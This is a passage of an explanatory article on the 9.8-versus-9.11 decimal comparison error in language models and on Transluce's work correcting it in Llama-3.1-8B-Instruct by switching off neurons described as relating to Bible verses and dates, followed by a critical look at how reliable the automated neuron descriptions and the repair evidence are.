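# Transluce's 9.8 versus 9.11 case study: correcting a number comparison by switching off neurons

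## The error and the model in which it was studied

In 2024, many large language models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The right answer is 9.8, because 9.8 equals 9.80, and 80 hundredths are more than 11 hundredths. Many of the public examples used 9.9 instead of 9.8, but the mistake is the same.

The error later became a test case for interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a model's output from the computations inside it. In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce corrected the error in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by switching off groups of the model's internal units. According to machine-written descriptions, those units respond to things such as Bible verses, dates and the September 11 attacks.

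### How the error became known, and whether models still make it

The error reached a wide public through a Chinese television show. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a South China Morning Post report of 18 July, the singer Sun Nan beat Chanté Moore on *Singer 2024* with 13.8% of the online vote against 13.11%. Some viewers joked that 13.11 was the larger number, and one commenter suggested asking an AI. Two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Baixiaoying, first gave the wrong answer, then corrected it after the user led them through the problem step by step. The test then went viral through posts on X by Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all put 9.11 above 9.9. Goodside said the test drew attention because models had become so much better at mathematics that the remaining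 errors were shocking.

On the same day, Zhang (2024) reported in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* that eight of 12 popular models answered wrongly. Such counts were not very stable. The Star reported that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao answered correctly, using a comparison of two sums of money, while TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) listed Doubao among the failures. Both reports may well be accurate, since chatbot output is partly random and small changes of wording can change the answer. In *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person found on 20 August that GPT-4o no longer made the error, but later posters still got it. By November the error had entered the research literature, where *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used it as the opening example of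 a surprising mistake by models that can solve Olympiad-level problems.

A year later the leading models had mostly stopped making the error. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, asked several models the plain question in July 2025, and all of them treated the numbers as decimals and answered 9.9. A similar error appeared the next month in OpenAI's GPT-5. Within a day of the launch, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* reported that the model had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, whose solution is x = 0.79. In a forum thread called *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a user ran the equation 50 times on each version of GPT-5. The chat version, which answers without a reasoning stage, was right 4 times, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was right 47 times. The chat version's success rate varied between roughly 10% and 45% depending on the line breaks in the prompt. According to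 another post in the thread, the chat version got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right.

By mid-2026 the original question was easy for current models. In a comparison on the company Opper's website, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 all ranked 9.9 above 9.11, and Opper got the same result from smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August (Ni, 2026), still presents "9.11 > 9.9" as a frequent mistake of state-of-the-art systems. That is hard to reconcile with Ni's tests of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, in which the models had trouble comparing decimals only when the numbers were longer.

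However, a published model stays the same while newer models improve. Sandoval (2025) still reproduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, though only in some prompt formats.

### Four readings that give the same wrong order

The answer 9.11 is correct if the two numbers are not decimals. Liang notes that version 9.11 of a piece of software comes after version 9.9, section 9.11 of a book comes after section 9.9, and Matthew 9:11 comes after Matthew 9:9. Read as dates, 9.11 is later than 9.8 whether the month comes first (8 and 11 September) or the day does (9 August and 9 November). A reader with no such context in mind can also arrive at 9.11 by treating the digits after the point as a whole number.

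| Reading | 9.8 | 9.11 | Why 9.11 comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | version 9.8 | version 9.11 | release 11 follows release 8 |
| Date | 9/8 | 9/11 | 11 September is three days later |
| Chapter and verse | 9:8 | 9:11 | verse 11 follows verse 8 |
| Digits after the point as a whole number | 9, then 8 | 9, then 11 | 11 is more than 8 |

Underneath, the procedure is the same in every row. The reader splits each number at the point into two whole numbers, compares the first parts, and goes on to the second parts if the first are equal. So 9.8 becomes (9, 8), 9.11 becomes (9, 11), and 11 beats 8. Decimal notation requires one more step, which is to divide the digits after the point by a power of ten that depends on how many digits there are:

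9.8 = 9 + 8/10 = 9.80

9.11 = 9 + 11/100 = 9.11

If both numbers have the same number of digits after the decimal point, the extra step changes nothing and the two procedures agree. This may be why the chat version of GPT-5 could solve 5.90 − 5.11 but not 5.9 − 5.11.

A model that answers 9.11 could therefore be following any of the four readings, and the answer alone doesn't show which, because 9.8 and 9.11 both make sense under all four. Different numbers would help a little. For example, 9.45 can't be a date, though it can be a version number.

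TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi gave the right answer after users added the words "in terms of numerical value", which suggests that they may first have taken the numbers for something else. But a user who adds a clarification is also hinting that the first answer was wrong. Liang found the opposite confusion in newer models. Asked which *version* is bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and justified it with decimal arithmetic, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but gave an explanation that mixed up versions and decimals. Models can evidently misread versions as decimals, but these examples don't show that they make the reverse mistake.

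*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models to use search and calculation tools, reproduces an example of the whole-number reading from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's written reasoning on 9.11 and 9.8 is that the whole parts are equal and 11 is greater than 8, so .11 is greater than .8. Zhang relayed the same explanation for the 2024 failures. It describes the error accurately but does not explain why a model trained on many correct decimal comparisons should treat .11 as eleven. An association with version numbers or verses could be the cause, but finding out requires looking at the computation inside a model.

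### Tokens, layers and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Meta released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with about eight billion parameters, in July 2024. Anyone can download it, so outside researchers can record and alter the numbers it computes while producing an answer, which they cannot do with GPT-4o or Claude.

The model reads and writes text in units called tokens. It reads 9.11 as three tokens, "9", "." and "11", and 9.8 as "9", "." and "8". Models differ in how they split numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 needs two tokens for a two-digit number, whereas Llama 3 has a single token for each. In Llama 3's vocabulary "9" is entry 24 and "10" is entry 605, so the entry numbers don't reflect that ten is one more than nine. Treating "11" as a single token, comparable to the single token "8", cannot fully explain the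 error, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct splits "11" into two tokens and makes the same mistake.

The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then updates the vectors in 32 successive layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, so the position where the model begins its answer can draw on both numbers in the question. The other part of each layer is a feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Its scalar units are called MLP neurons, or neurons for short. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 14,336 neurons per layer, or 458,752 in the whole model.

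The activation of a neuron is the number it outputs at a given token. In this model the formula is

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

Here z is the vector that enters the MLP at that token, and w₁ and w₂ are two lists of weights that the neuron learned in training. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings large negative inputs close to zero, so the first factor works roughly like a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too.

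A neuron may respond to one kind of text with strongly positive activations and to another with strongly negative ones, so saying what a neuron "is about" requires knowing the sign of its activation on the text in question. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose most positive activations come from text about the "east coast" and the eastern Sierra, and whose most negative ones come from text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. They call the two sides the neuron's polarities and describe each separately.

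Each neuron also has a fixed output vector. The layer multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the token's vector, which later layers use. Deactivating a group of neurons means setting their activations to zero while the model runs, so that they add nothing to the token's vector. The model's weights do not change. If the answer changes, the activations had some influence on it.

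### Transluce's two write-ups

Transluce published two pieces of work on this model in October 2024. In one, Kevin Meng, Vincent Huang, Neil Chowdhury, Dami Choi, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann presented Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons were active or influential when the model produced a given text and lets the user switch off groups of them. The comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 is one of their worked examples, and they followed it with a wider test in which switching off neurons made the model more accurate at comparing numbers. Monitor needs a readable label for every neuron, and Choi and colleagues supplied these labels in the companion piece, which introduces a method for writing neuron descriptions automatically and a database of descriptions covering the whole model.

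The neuron descriptions were checked more thoroughly than the Monitor system. Choi and colleagues compared their descriptions with those of a human annotator and varied parts of the method to see how much each contributed. These checks test how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, not whether the neuron causes a particular mistake. Transluce labels the Monitor write-up a "technical demonstration". The team tested the system but did not carry out detailed ablations and controls, which are experiments that remove or replace one ingredient at a time to find out which of them produces the effect. This standard is reasonable for demonstrating a new tool, but it gives weak support to a claim about why a model makes an error.

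Choi and colleagues do claim that users of the interface can already pinpoint "previously unknown spurious correlations" that underlie known failures of the model. A spurious correlation is an association learned in training that is irrelevant to the question at hand, such as a link between the string 9.11 and a date. Yet in the same discussion they mention "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content, and suggest that these neurons may be misfiring because the model stores several concepts in the same units. If so, a neuron with a biblical description could be active on 9.11 even if the model is not representing the number as a verse.

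The question is therefore whether the repair revealed the cause of the error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may have answered 9.11 because it associated the two numbers with verses and dates, in which case switching off the neurons corrected the answer by removing those associations. Or the neurons that Transluce switched off may affect the comparison in some other way that their descriptions do not capture.

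## How the neurons were described, and how far the descriptions can be trusted

The idea that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct associated 9.8 and 9.11 with verses and dates comes from short phrases that a language model wrote about the active neurons, so it is only as reliable as those phrases.

### From text excerpts to a short description

The approach comes from OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. Choi and colleagues made the procedure cheaper and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

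Transluce first ran the model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots, and on ten billion tokens of web pages from the FineWeb dataset. The excerpts were at most 95 tokens long, including a standard 30-token chat header. For each polarity of each neuron, the team kept the excerpts that produced the most extreme activations and called them exemplars.

A language model called the explainer then read 10 to 20 exemplars, in which double braces marked the tokens with the strongest activations, and wrote a phrase for what those tokens had in common. The explainer was a tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. To train it, the team had the original GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 neurons and used the best ones as training examples. The explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each polarity of every neuron in the model being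 studied, about 23 million in total.

To choose among the candidates, the team used a simulator, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tuned to predict activations. The simulator reads a description and an excerpt and gives each token a whole number from 0 to 10. The simulation score of a description is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

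Here aₜ is the real activation at token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over all tokens in 25 excerpts that the explainer had not seen. Twenty have the strongest activations in a held-out part of the text, and five are random. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means no linear relation. The candidate with the highest score went into the database.

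For the positive polarity of neuron 8883 in layer 31, Choi and colleagues show five candidates, given here in shortened form:

| Candidate description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or questions about quality | 0.08 |
| Specific marked words, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
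| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The exemplars include a notice to shareholders with the word "ABLE", a bug report marked "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence about black holes with "stabilito", and a Russian sentence with "наборов". They share the letters "ab", in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, but no topic. The candidate description about stability barely predicts the activations, though it may look reasonable after a glance at the Italian sentence. If each neuron had been given only one attempt, a description like this could easily have ended up in the database.

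### What a simulation score of 0.61 means

Labelling every neuron in the model cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. To check the quality of the machine descriptions, a member of the team wrote descriptions by hand for 100 random neurons, using the same exemplars and revising the wording with the help of the simulator. On fresh excerpts, the machine descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The machine descriptions scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

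This comparison somewhat favours the machine. The explainer had 25 attempts per neuron and the human about three, and the team had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with an untuned simulator, the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The machine descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the human. So the machine descriptions are probably about as good as those of a careful person with a few minutes per neuron. Their absolute quality is less clear, since the same descriptions score 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with the untuned one.

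Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For a neuron with a score of 0.61, this is about 37% of the variation in its activations. For a score of 0.38, it is only 14%. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the simulator's mistakes rather than from a poor description. Scores also vary widely around the average, and in layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers they form two separate clusters.

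A high score can also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring excerpts will contain "2000", because the neuron fires strongly there, but a few random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the wrong half of the description rarely lowers the score. The paper makes this point about OpenAI's scoring, which used five top excerpts and five random ones, but it applies equally to Transluce's, which used twenty top excerpts and five random ones. In the same way, a neuron that responds to any two small numbers with a punctuation mark between them could get a high score for "Bible verses" if the excerpts that activated it most happened to be verses.

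Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best OpenAI descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8, on sentences written or selected for the test. A neuron fired 64% of the time when a word or phrase fitted its description, but the text fitted the description only 50% of the time when the neuron fired. The second figure matters more for the 9.11 case, where an observer sees an active neuron and infers from its description what the model is representing. Transluce's descriptions may do better, because they come from a stronger procedure and a different model, but Choi and colleagues did not report this kind of test. They did write, based on their experience with Monitor, that a score measuring precision is needed.

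### Weaker activations and polysemantic neurons

Each description summarises the 10 to 20 excerpts, out of a very large collection, that activated the neuron most strongly, and the neuron may be much less active on 9.11. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that neurons with a large influence on an answer sometimes fire below the range that the descriptions cover.

A neuron's activation is the product of two factors, so it is positive when both are positive and also when both are negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) argue in *GLUScope* that researchers should examine all four combinations of signs separately, whereas Transluce's database has one description for each sign of the product. For one neuron in OLMo-7B, they found no obvious pattern in the excerpts with the strongest activations from two positive factors. The strongest activations from two negative factors were mostly at places where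 "again" was a likely next word. The SiLU function's negative values are small, so activations from two negative factors tend to be weak, and a list of the strongest positive activations would have missed them.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Choi and colleagues suspected that their misfiring "bible" neurons were also polysemantic.

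It is unclear how common such neurons are in Llama. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to split long explanations of a neuron into single conditions, then grouped the conditions by meaning. It counted between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, about twice as many as in two smaller models, and concluded that single descriptions leave out most of what a neuron responds to. But it studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer rather than a random sample, and many of the concepts it counted are closely related. For one neuron in layer 5, all six final descriptions concern programming code, including comment signs, unfinished fragments and added lines. Another neuron's three descriptions are the town of Rolla, towns known for an institution, and towns in general. A single phrase could describe either neuron fairly well.

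Some researchers now think the field has exaggerated the problem of single neurons representing unrelated concepts. Cammarata's working hypothesis, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that researchers misread most of the classic evidence for it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this with experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. Descriptions written by AI agents were enough to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

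These results make it less worrying that the descriptions are based on strong activations, but they don't remove the problem. The influential activations in Qwen lie roughly in the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range, a much wider band than 10 to 20 excerpts out of billions of tokens. The 95% accuracy is for telling relevant passages from random text, which is easier than telling Bible verses from decimals.

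### What a neuron does to the output

Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires would not cover its effect on the answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 pushes the model towards the word "John" in prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but Transluce's description of the neuron does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts, when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is simple. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

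Huang and colleagues also measured the neurons' effects on the model's output. They gave GPT-2 XL sentences that depended on a concept, such as a comparison of two years, and replaced the activations of neurons whose descriptions mentioned that concept with their activations on a different sentence. If the neurons carried the concept, the output should have changed to match the other sentence. For most concepts, the replacement worked no better than with randomly chosen neurons. Neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen directly for their activations on the relevant words.

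The best evidence in favour of Transluce's descriptions came later, from research on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's units that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Because of polysemantic neurons, many researchers had stopped building circuits from neurons and used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a long list of features, most of them zero:

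f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

The matrix W and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned in training, and g is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder then reconstructs x from the few features that remain. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the error contains some of the model's computation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits built with sparse autoencoders. They tested subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They fixed all but a chosen set of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B at their average activations and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb form. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve that preference almost completely. Earlier comparisons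 had treated the combined output of a layer as "the neurons". Using the individual activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron's activation raises or lowers the score of a chosen output token, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

The same team then used Transluce's descriptions to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution identified 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group, multiplying its activations by a chosen number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name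 the capitals of other states. Steering just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

The descriptions can help researchers find neurons that do roughly what the descriptions suggest. But the Dallas example was favourable, because the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the influential neurons, partly because their descriptions made sense, and knew from earlier work on another model which steps to look for. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", which nobody would connect with Texas without measuring the neuron's effect.

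Studying neurons has since become more common. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Those explanations could cover at most 15% of the neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but the neurons were chosen by their effect on the output as well as by their descriptions.

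In April 2026 Arora, Wu and colleagues, the researchers behind the Dallas circuit, published *ADAG*, a system that describes neurons' effects directly. They argue that exemplars give too local a picture. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore measures which tokens in the whole prompt drive a neuron and which output tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. It groups neurons with similar profiles and writes two descriptions of each group, one of its inputs, using Transluce's explainer and simulator, and one of its effects.

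On the Dallas question, the team switched off one group at a time. Most groups made little difference on their own, but two had effects that fit their labels. Without the group "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without the group "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

A second experiment shows that a successful deactivation can still suggest the wrong cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses to a prompt in which a hurried user asks about five leftover pills. Deactivating a group of 51 neurons labeled "urgent medication reminders" reduced this to zero. Arora and colleagues found that the group acts mainly at the last token before the response, and they think that in this case it makes the model follow instructions in general. The label and the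 successful deactivation suggest instead that the model gave bad advice because it associated the prompt with medication reminders.

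## The case that associations with Bible verses and dates cause the error

Transluce's explanation is based on three steps. Meng and colleagues first looked at which neurons were active or influential when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the wrong answer. They then switched off groups of these neurons to see whether the answer changed, and repeated this test on many similar questions.

### Which neurons were active

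Monitor can rank neurons in two ways, and the simpler one uses their activations. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, this ranking showed one group of neurons described as relating to the September 11 attacks and another described as relating to gravity. The number 9.8 is associated with gravity because falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 m/s².

Only the first group could explain the error. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, and reading the two numbers as dates puts 9.11 after 9.8. The gravity neurons don't explain it, because the 9.8 in 9.8 m/s² is an ordinary decimal, and a model that read the number this way should have had less trouble with the comparison. A ranking by activation can therefore include associations unrelated to the mistake. Sandoval calls Monitor's approach "correlational observability", which fairly describes this first step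 but not the deactivation experiments that followed.

### Which neurons influenced the answer

The second ranking uses attribution, the estimate of a neuron's effect on a chosen output token:

attribution = e × ∂z/∂e

Here e is the neuron's activation and z is the logarithm of the output token's probability. The gradient ∂z/∂e is the rate at which z changes when e changes slightly. The informative output token here is "11", because both possible answers begin with "9" and "." and first differ at the third token, which is either "11" or "8".

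The following numbers are invented to show how the two rankings can differ:

| Neuron | Activation e | Gradient ∂z/∂e | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Neuron A has the strongest activation but hardly affects the output. Neuron B is less active but affects it most. Neuron C makes "11" less likely. Neuron D has a negative activation but makes "11" more likely because its gradient is also negative.

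An attribution of 0.60 means that setting neuron B to zero should lower z by about 0.60. This multiplies the probability of "11" by exp(−0.60), or about 0.55, so a probability of 80% would fall to about 44%. The figure is an estimate because it assumes that the gradient stays the same as the neuron falls to zero, which is rarely quite true in a network with many nonlinear steps. The estimate is fast to compute because one backward pass yields the gradients of all 458,752 neurons, whereas switching them off one at a time would take 458,752 separate runs.

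Arora and colleagues found their circuits with a better attribution method that refines this one. It also multiplies activation by gradient, but computes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model in which linear steps replace the main nonlinear ones. For example, the copy keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for the given prompt. This method outperforms integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient over several intermediate activations. That suggests the choice of attribution method makes a real difference to which neurons look important, so Monitor's ranking for the 9.11 question is probably only roughly right.

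When Meng and colleagues ranked the neurons by attribution, neurons described as responding to Bible verses also appeared. This is better evidence than the first ranking provided, because these neurons seemed to affect the output as well as being active. Reading the numbers as verses or dates would also produce this error, since verse 9:11 comes after 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8.

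### How Monitor groups the neurons

These patterns are hard to find in a long list of neurons, so Monitor has an AI linter, named after the tools programmers use to flag suspicious code. The linter takes the highly ranked neurons, groups those whose descriptions are similar in meaning, and points out groups that seem out of place in the prompt.

Grouping texts by meaning usually relies on embeddings. A language model converts each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The descriptions "Citations of the Psalms" and "verse numbers in Matthew" would be close together even though they share no words, while "terrorist attacks in New York" would be further away. A clustering procedure then groups nearby descriptions, and each cluster can get a short label.

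Clusters are also more reliable than single neurons in one respect, because a single description may be wrong, but a dozen neurons are less likely to all get descriptions about the Bible by accident. But the linter searches for unexpected clusters. A cluster about Bible verses stands out in a question about arithmetic, while one about decimal numbers would look normal even if it caused the error.

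### Switching off the neurons

To change the model's behaviour, a Monitor user types a phrase, and the system finds the neurons whose descriptions match it best. Meng and colleagues entered "bible verses" and set the activations of the 500 best-matching neurons to zero. They did the same with "terrorist attacks". The model then answered correctly that 9.8 is bigger.

The two groups contain at most 1,000 neurons, or about 0.2% of the total. Their number matters less than how Monitor selected them. It used only the descriptions and did not measure each neuron's effect on the answer. If the team had instead switched off the 500 neurons with the highest attribution for the token "11", that token would almost certainly have become less likely, whatever the neurons represented, and a corrected answer would have shown little about the cause of the error. Selecting neurons by their descriptions does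 not guarantee that the token becomes less likely. If the descriptions had nothing to do with the neurons' role in the comparison, switching off the "bible verses" group should have had about the same effect as switching off 500 neurons at random.

The team chose the two phrases after seeing which groups appeared in the rankings, so the selection was not completely independent of the question. But the rankings determined only the topics, and many of the 500 neurons for each phrase may have had little to do with this particular prompt.

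A user of Monitor reported a similar correction in a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the organisation's founders on the forum LessWrong. Llama answered zero when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "berry". Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

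Both cases concern a single prompt, which is weak evidence. If the model is close to undecided between two answers, many small disturbances could change its answer. A user who tries several groups of neurons and reports the one that works will also find successful repairs fairly often.

### The test on 1,280 questions

Meng and colleagues therefore tested whether the same deactivation helps with other numbers. They asked the model to compare X.Y with X.Z, where X runs from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. With two phrasings of the question and both orders of the two numbers, this makes 20 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 questions. The right answer is always X.Y, because its fractional part is at least 0.6 and that of X.Z is at most 0.13.

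| Neurons switched off | Accuracy | Wrong answers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 576 |
| Random neurons | 54–57% | 550–589 |
| Bible verses | 76% | 307 |
| Individual concepts suggested by the linter, including Bible verses | 55–76% | 307–576 |
| Bible verses, dates and phone versions together | 77% or 79% | 294 or 269 |

The last row has two percentages because the write-up gives 79% in the table accompanying its figure and 77% in the text. The difference is about 26 questions and does not affect the argument.

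Without any intervention, the model did only slightly better than a coin toss. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised its accuracy by 21 percentage points, which is far too much to be chance. If the questions were independent, random variation in a sample of this size would typically be around 1.4 points. The questions are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be many times larger for chance to explain the gain.

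The comparison with random neurons rules out the explanation that any disturbance corrects the error. Switching off some of the neuron groups that the linter suggested for other concepts made no difference, although Monitor had selected them by description in the same way. The choice of description evidently mattered a great deal.

Switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy, which also supports Transluce's reading. Removing parts of a trained network normally leaves its performance unchanged or makes it worse. If these neurons were mainly useful for comparing numbers, the model should have made more errors without them. The improvement shows that, on these questions, their combined activity pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

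The range of numbers helps separate the possible associations. Only 16 of the 1,280 questions contain 9.11, so neurons that respond specifically to the September 11 attacks could explain very few of the 576 errors. The numbers can be read as American dates, with the month first, only when X is 12 or less, which covers 768 questions. They can be read as chapter and verse in every question, because many books of the Bible have at least 20 chapters and most chapters have more than 13 verses. If the model confuses decimals with verses, it makes sense that the Bible-verse neurons had the largest effect of any single group.

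Switching off the neurons associated with dates and phone versions, as well as those associated with Bible verses, improved accuracy by only one to three points over switching off the Bible-verse neurons alone. The gain would probably be larger if the three associations caused separate errors. They may contribute to the same errors, since all three readings order the numbers the same way. Alternatively, the three groups may share many neurons or contain neurons with similar effects.

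The main weakness of the result is the number of errors that remain. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons reduced the wrong answers from about 576 to about 307, so 53% of them remained. Even the most favourable figure for the combined groups leaves 47%, so an explanation based on verses and dates accounts for about half of the problem at best. An accuracy of 76% is also poor for a task that a schoolchild can do.

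There are ways to reconcile this with Transluce's reading. A search for the 500 closest descriptions will miss neurons whose descriptions are inaccurate or use different words, and the model may have further associations, such as book sections, that the team did not switch off. Deactivation can also cause new errors. Arora and colleagues note that setting activations to zero may put a model into states it does not normally reach, and some of the 307 wrong answers could be side effects of this. However, there is little direct evidence for any of these possibilities.

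### What Transluce concluded, and how the press retold it

Meng and colleagues claim that switching off neurons related to concepts such as Bible verses makes the model better at comparing numbers, and the test supports this. They suggest, explicitly as speculation, that Bible verses matter so much because the model has many neurons for them, and these neurons also influence how it orders numbers that look like verses.

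They support this with a count of the descriptions in the database. Of the roughly 917,000 descriptions that Choi and colleagues produced, 3,990 are related to the Bible, or about one in 230. That is a lot for a single book, but not surprising given how often the Bible appears on the web in translations, commentaries and sermons. The count makes the explanation more plausible, because a model with thousands of Bible-related neurons has more ways to treat an ordinary number as a verse. But it does not show whether those neurons are active when the model compares decimals, or what they do there. A group of 500 neurons can also cover only a fraction of the Bible-related descriptions, which might be one reason so many errors remained.

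Some of the caution was lost when the story reached a wider audience. In November 2024, MIT Technology Review described the case in *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"*, an article about interpretability tools. It reported that Transluce had traced the question to parts of the model related to Bible verses and September 11. According to the article, the researchers concluded that the model could be reading the numbers as dates, and the order of sections in religious texts might also play a role. This is close to what Transluce wrote, but the article then says that once the researchers knew why the model made the error, they turned down those activations and got the right answer.

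Before deactivating the neurons, Meng and colleagues had a list of neurons, their descriptions and a plausible guess about the cause of the error. The corrected answer was the main evidence for that guess, but the article describes the repair as if they already knew the cause. The article also mentions only the single question, where the repair worked completely, and leaves out the larger test, in which about half of the errors remained.

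## Other explanations of the error and of the repair

Switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised accuracy from 55% to 76%, but associations with verses are only one possible explanation. The neurons may have pushed the model toward the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the Bible, or switching them off may have changed the model's answers without making it better at comparing numbers. The error could also come from how the model represents digits or from the format of the prompt.

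### Interference from many active concepts

Meng and colleagues raise one alternative explanation themselves. The question about 9.8 and 9.11 activates neurons with descriptions about topics such as gravity, terrorist attacks, Bible verses and dates. Together, these neurons could drown out a weaker signal about which number is larger. If so, switching off any large group of active neurons would help, and the Bible neurons would matter only because there are so many of them.

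The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out. Most neurons barely fire on a short question about two numbers, and changing an activation from 0.01 to zero has almost no effect. So switching off 500 random neurons removes much less activity than switching off 500 neurons related to a topic that Monitor has flagged as active.

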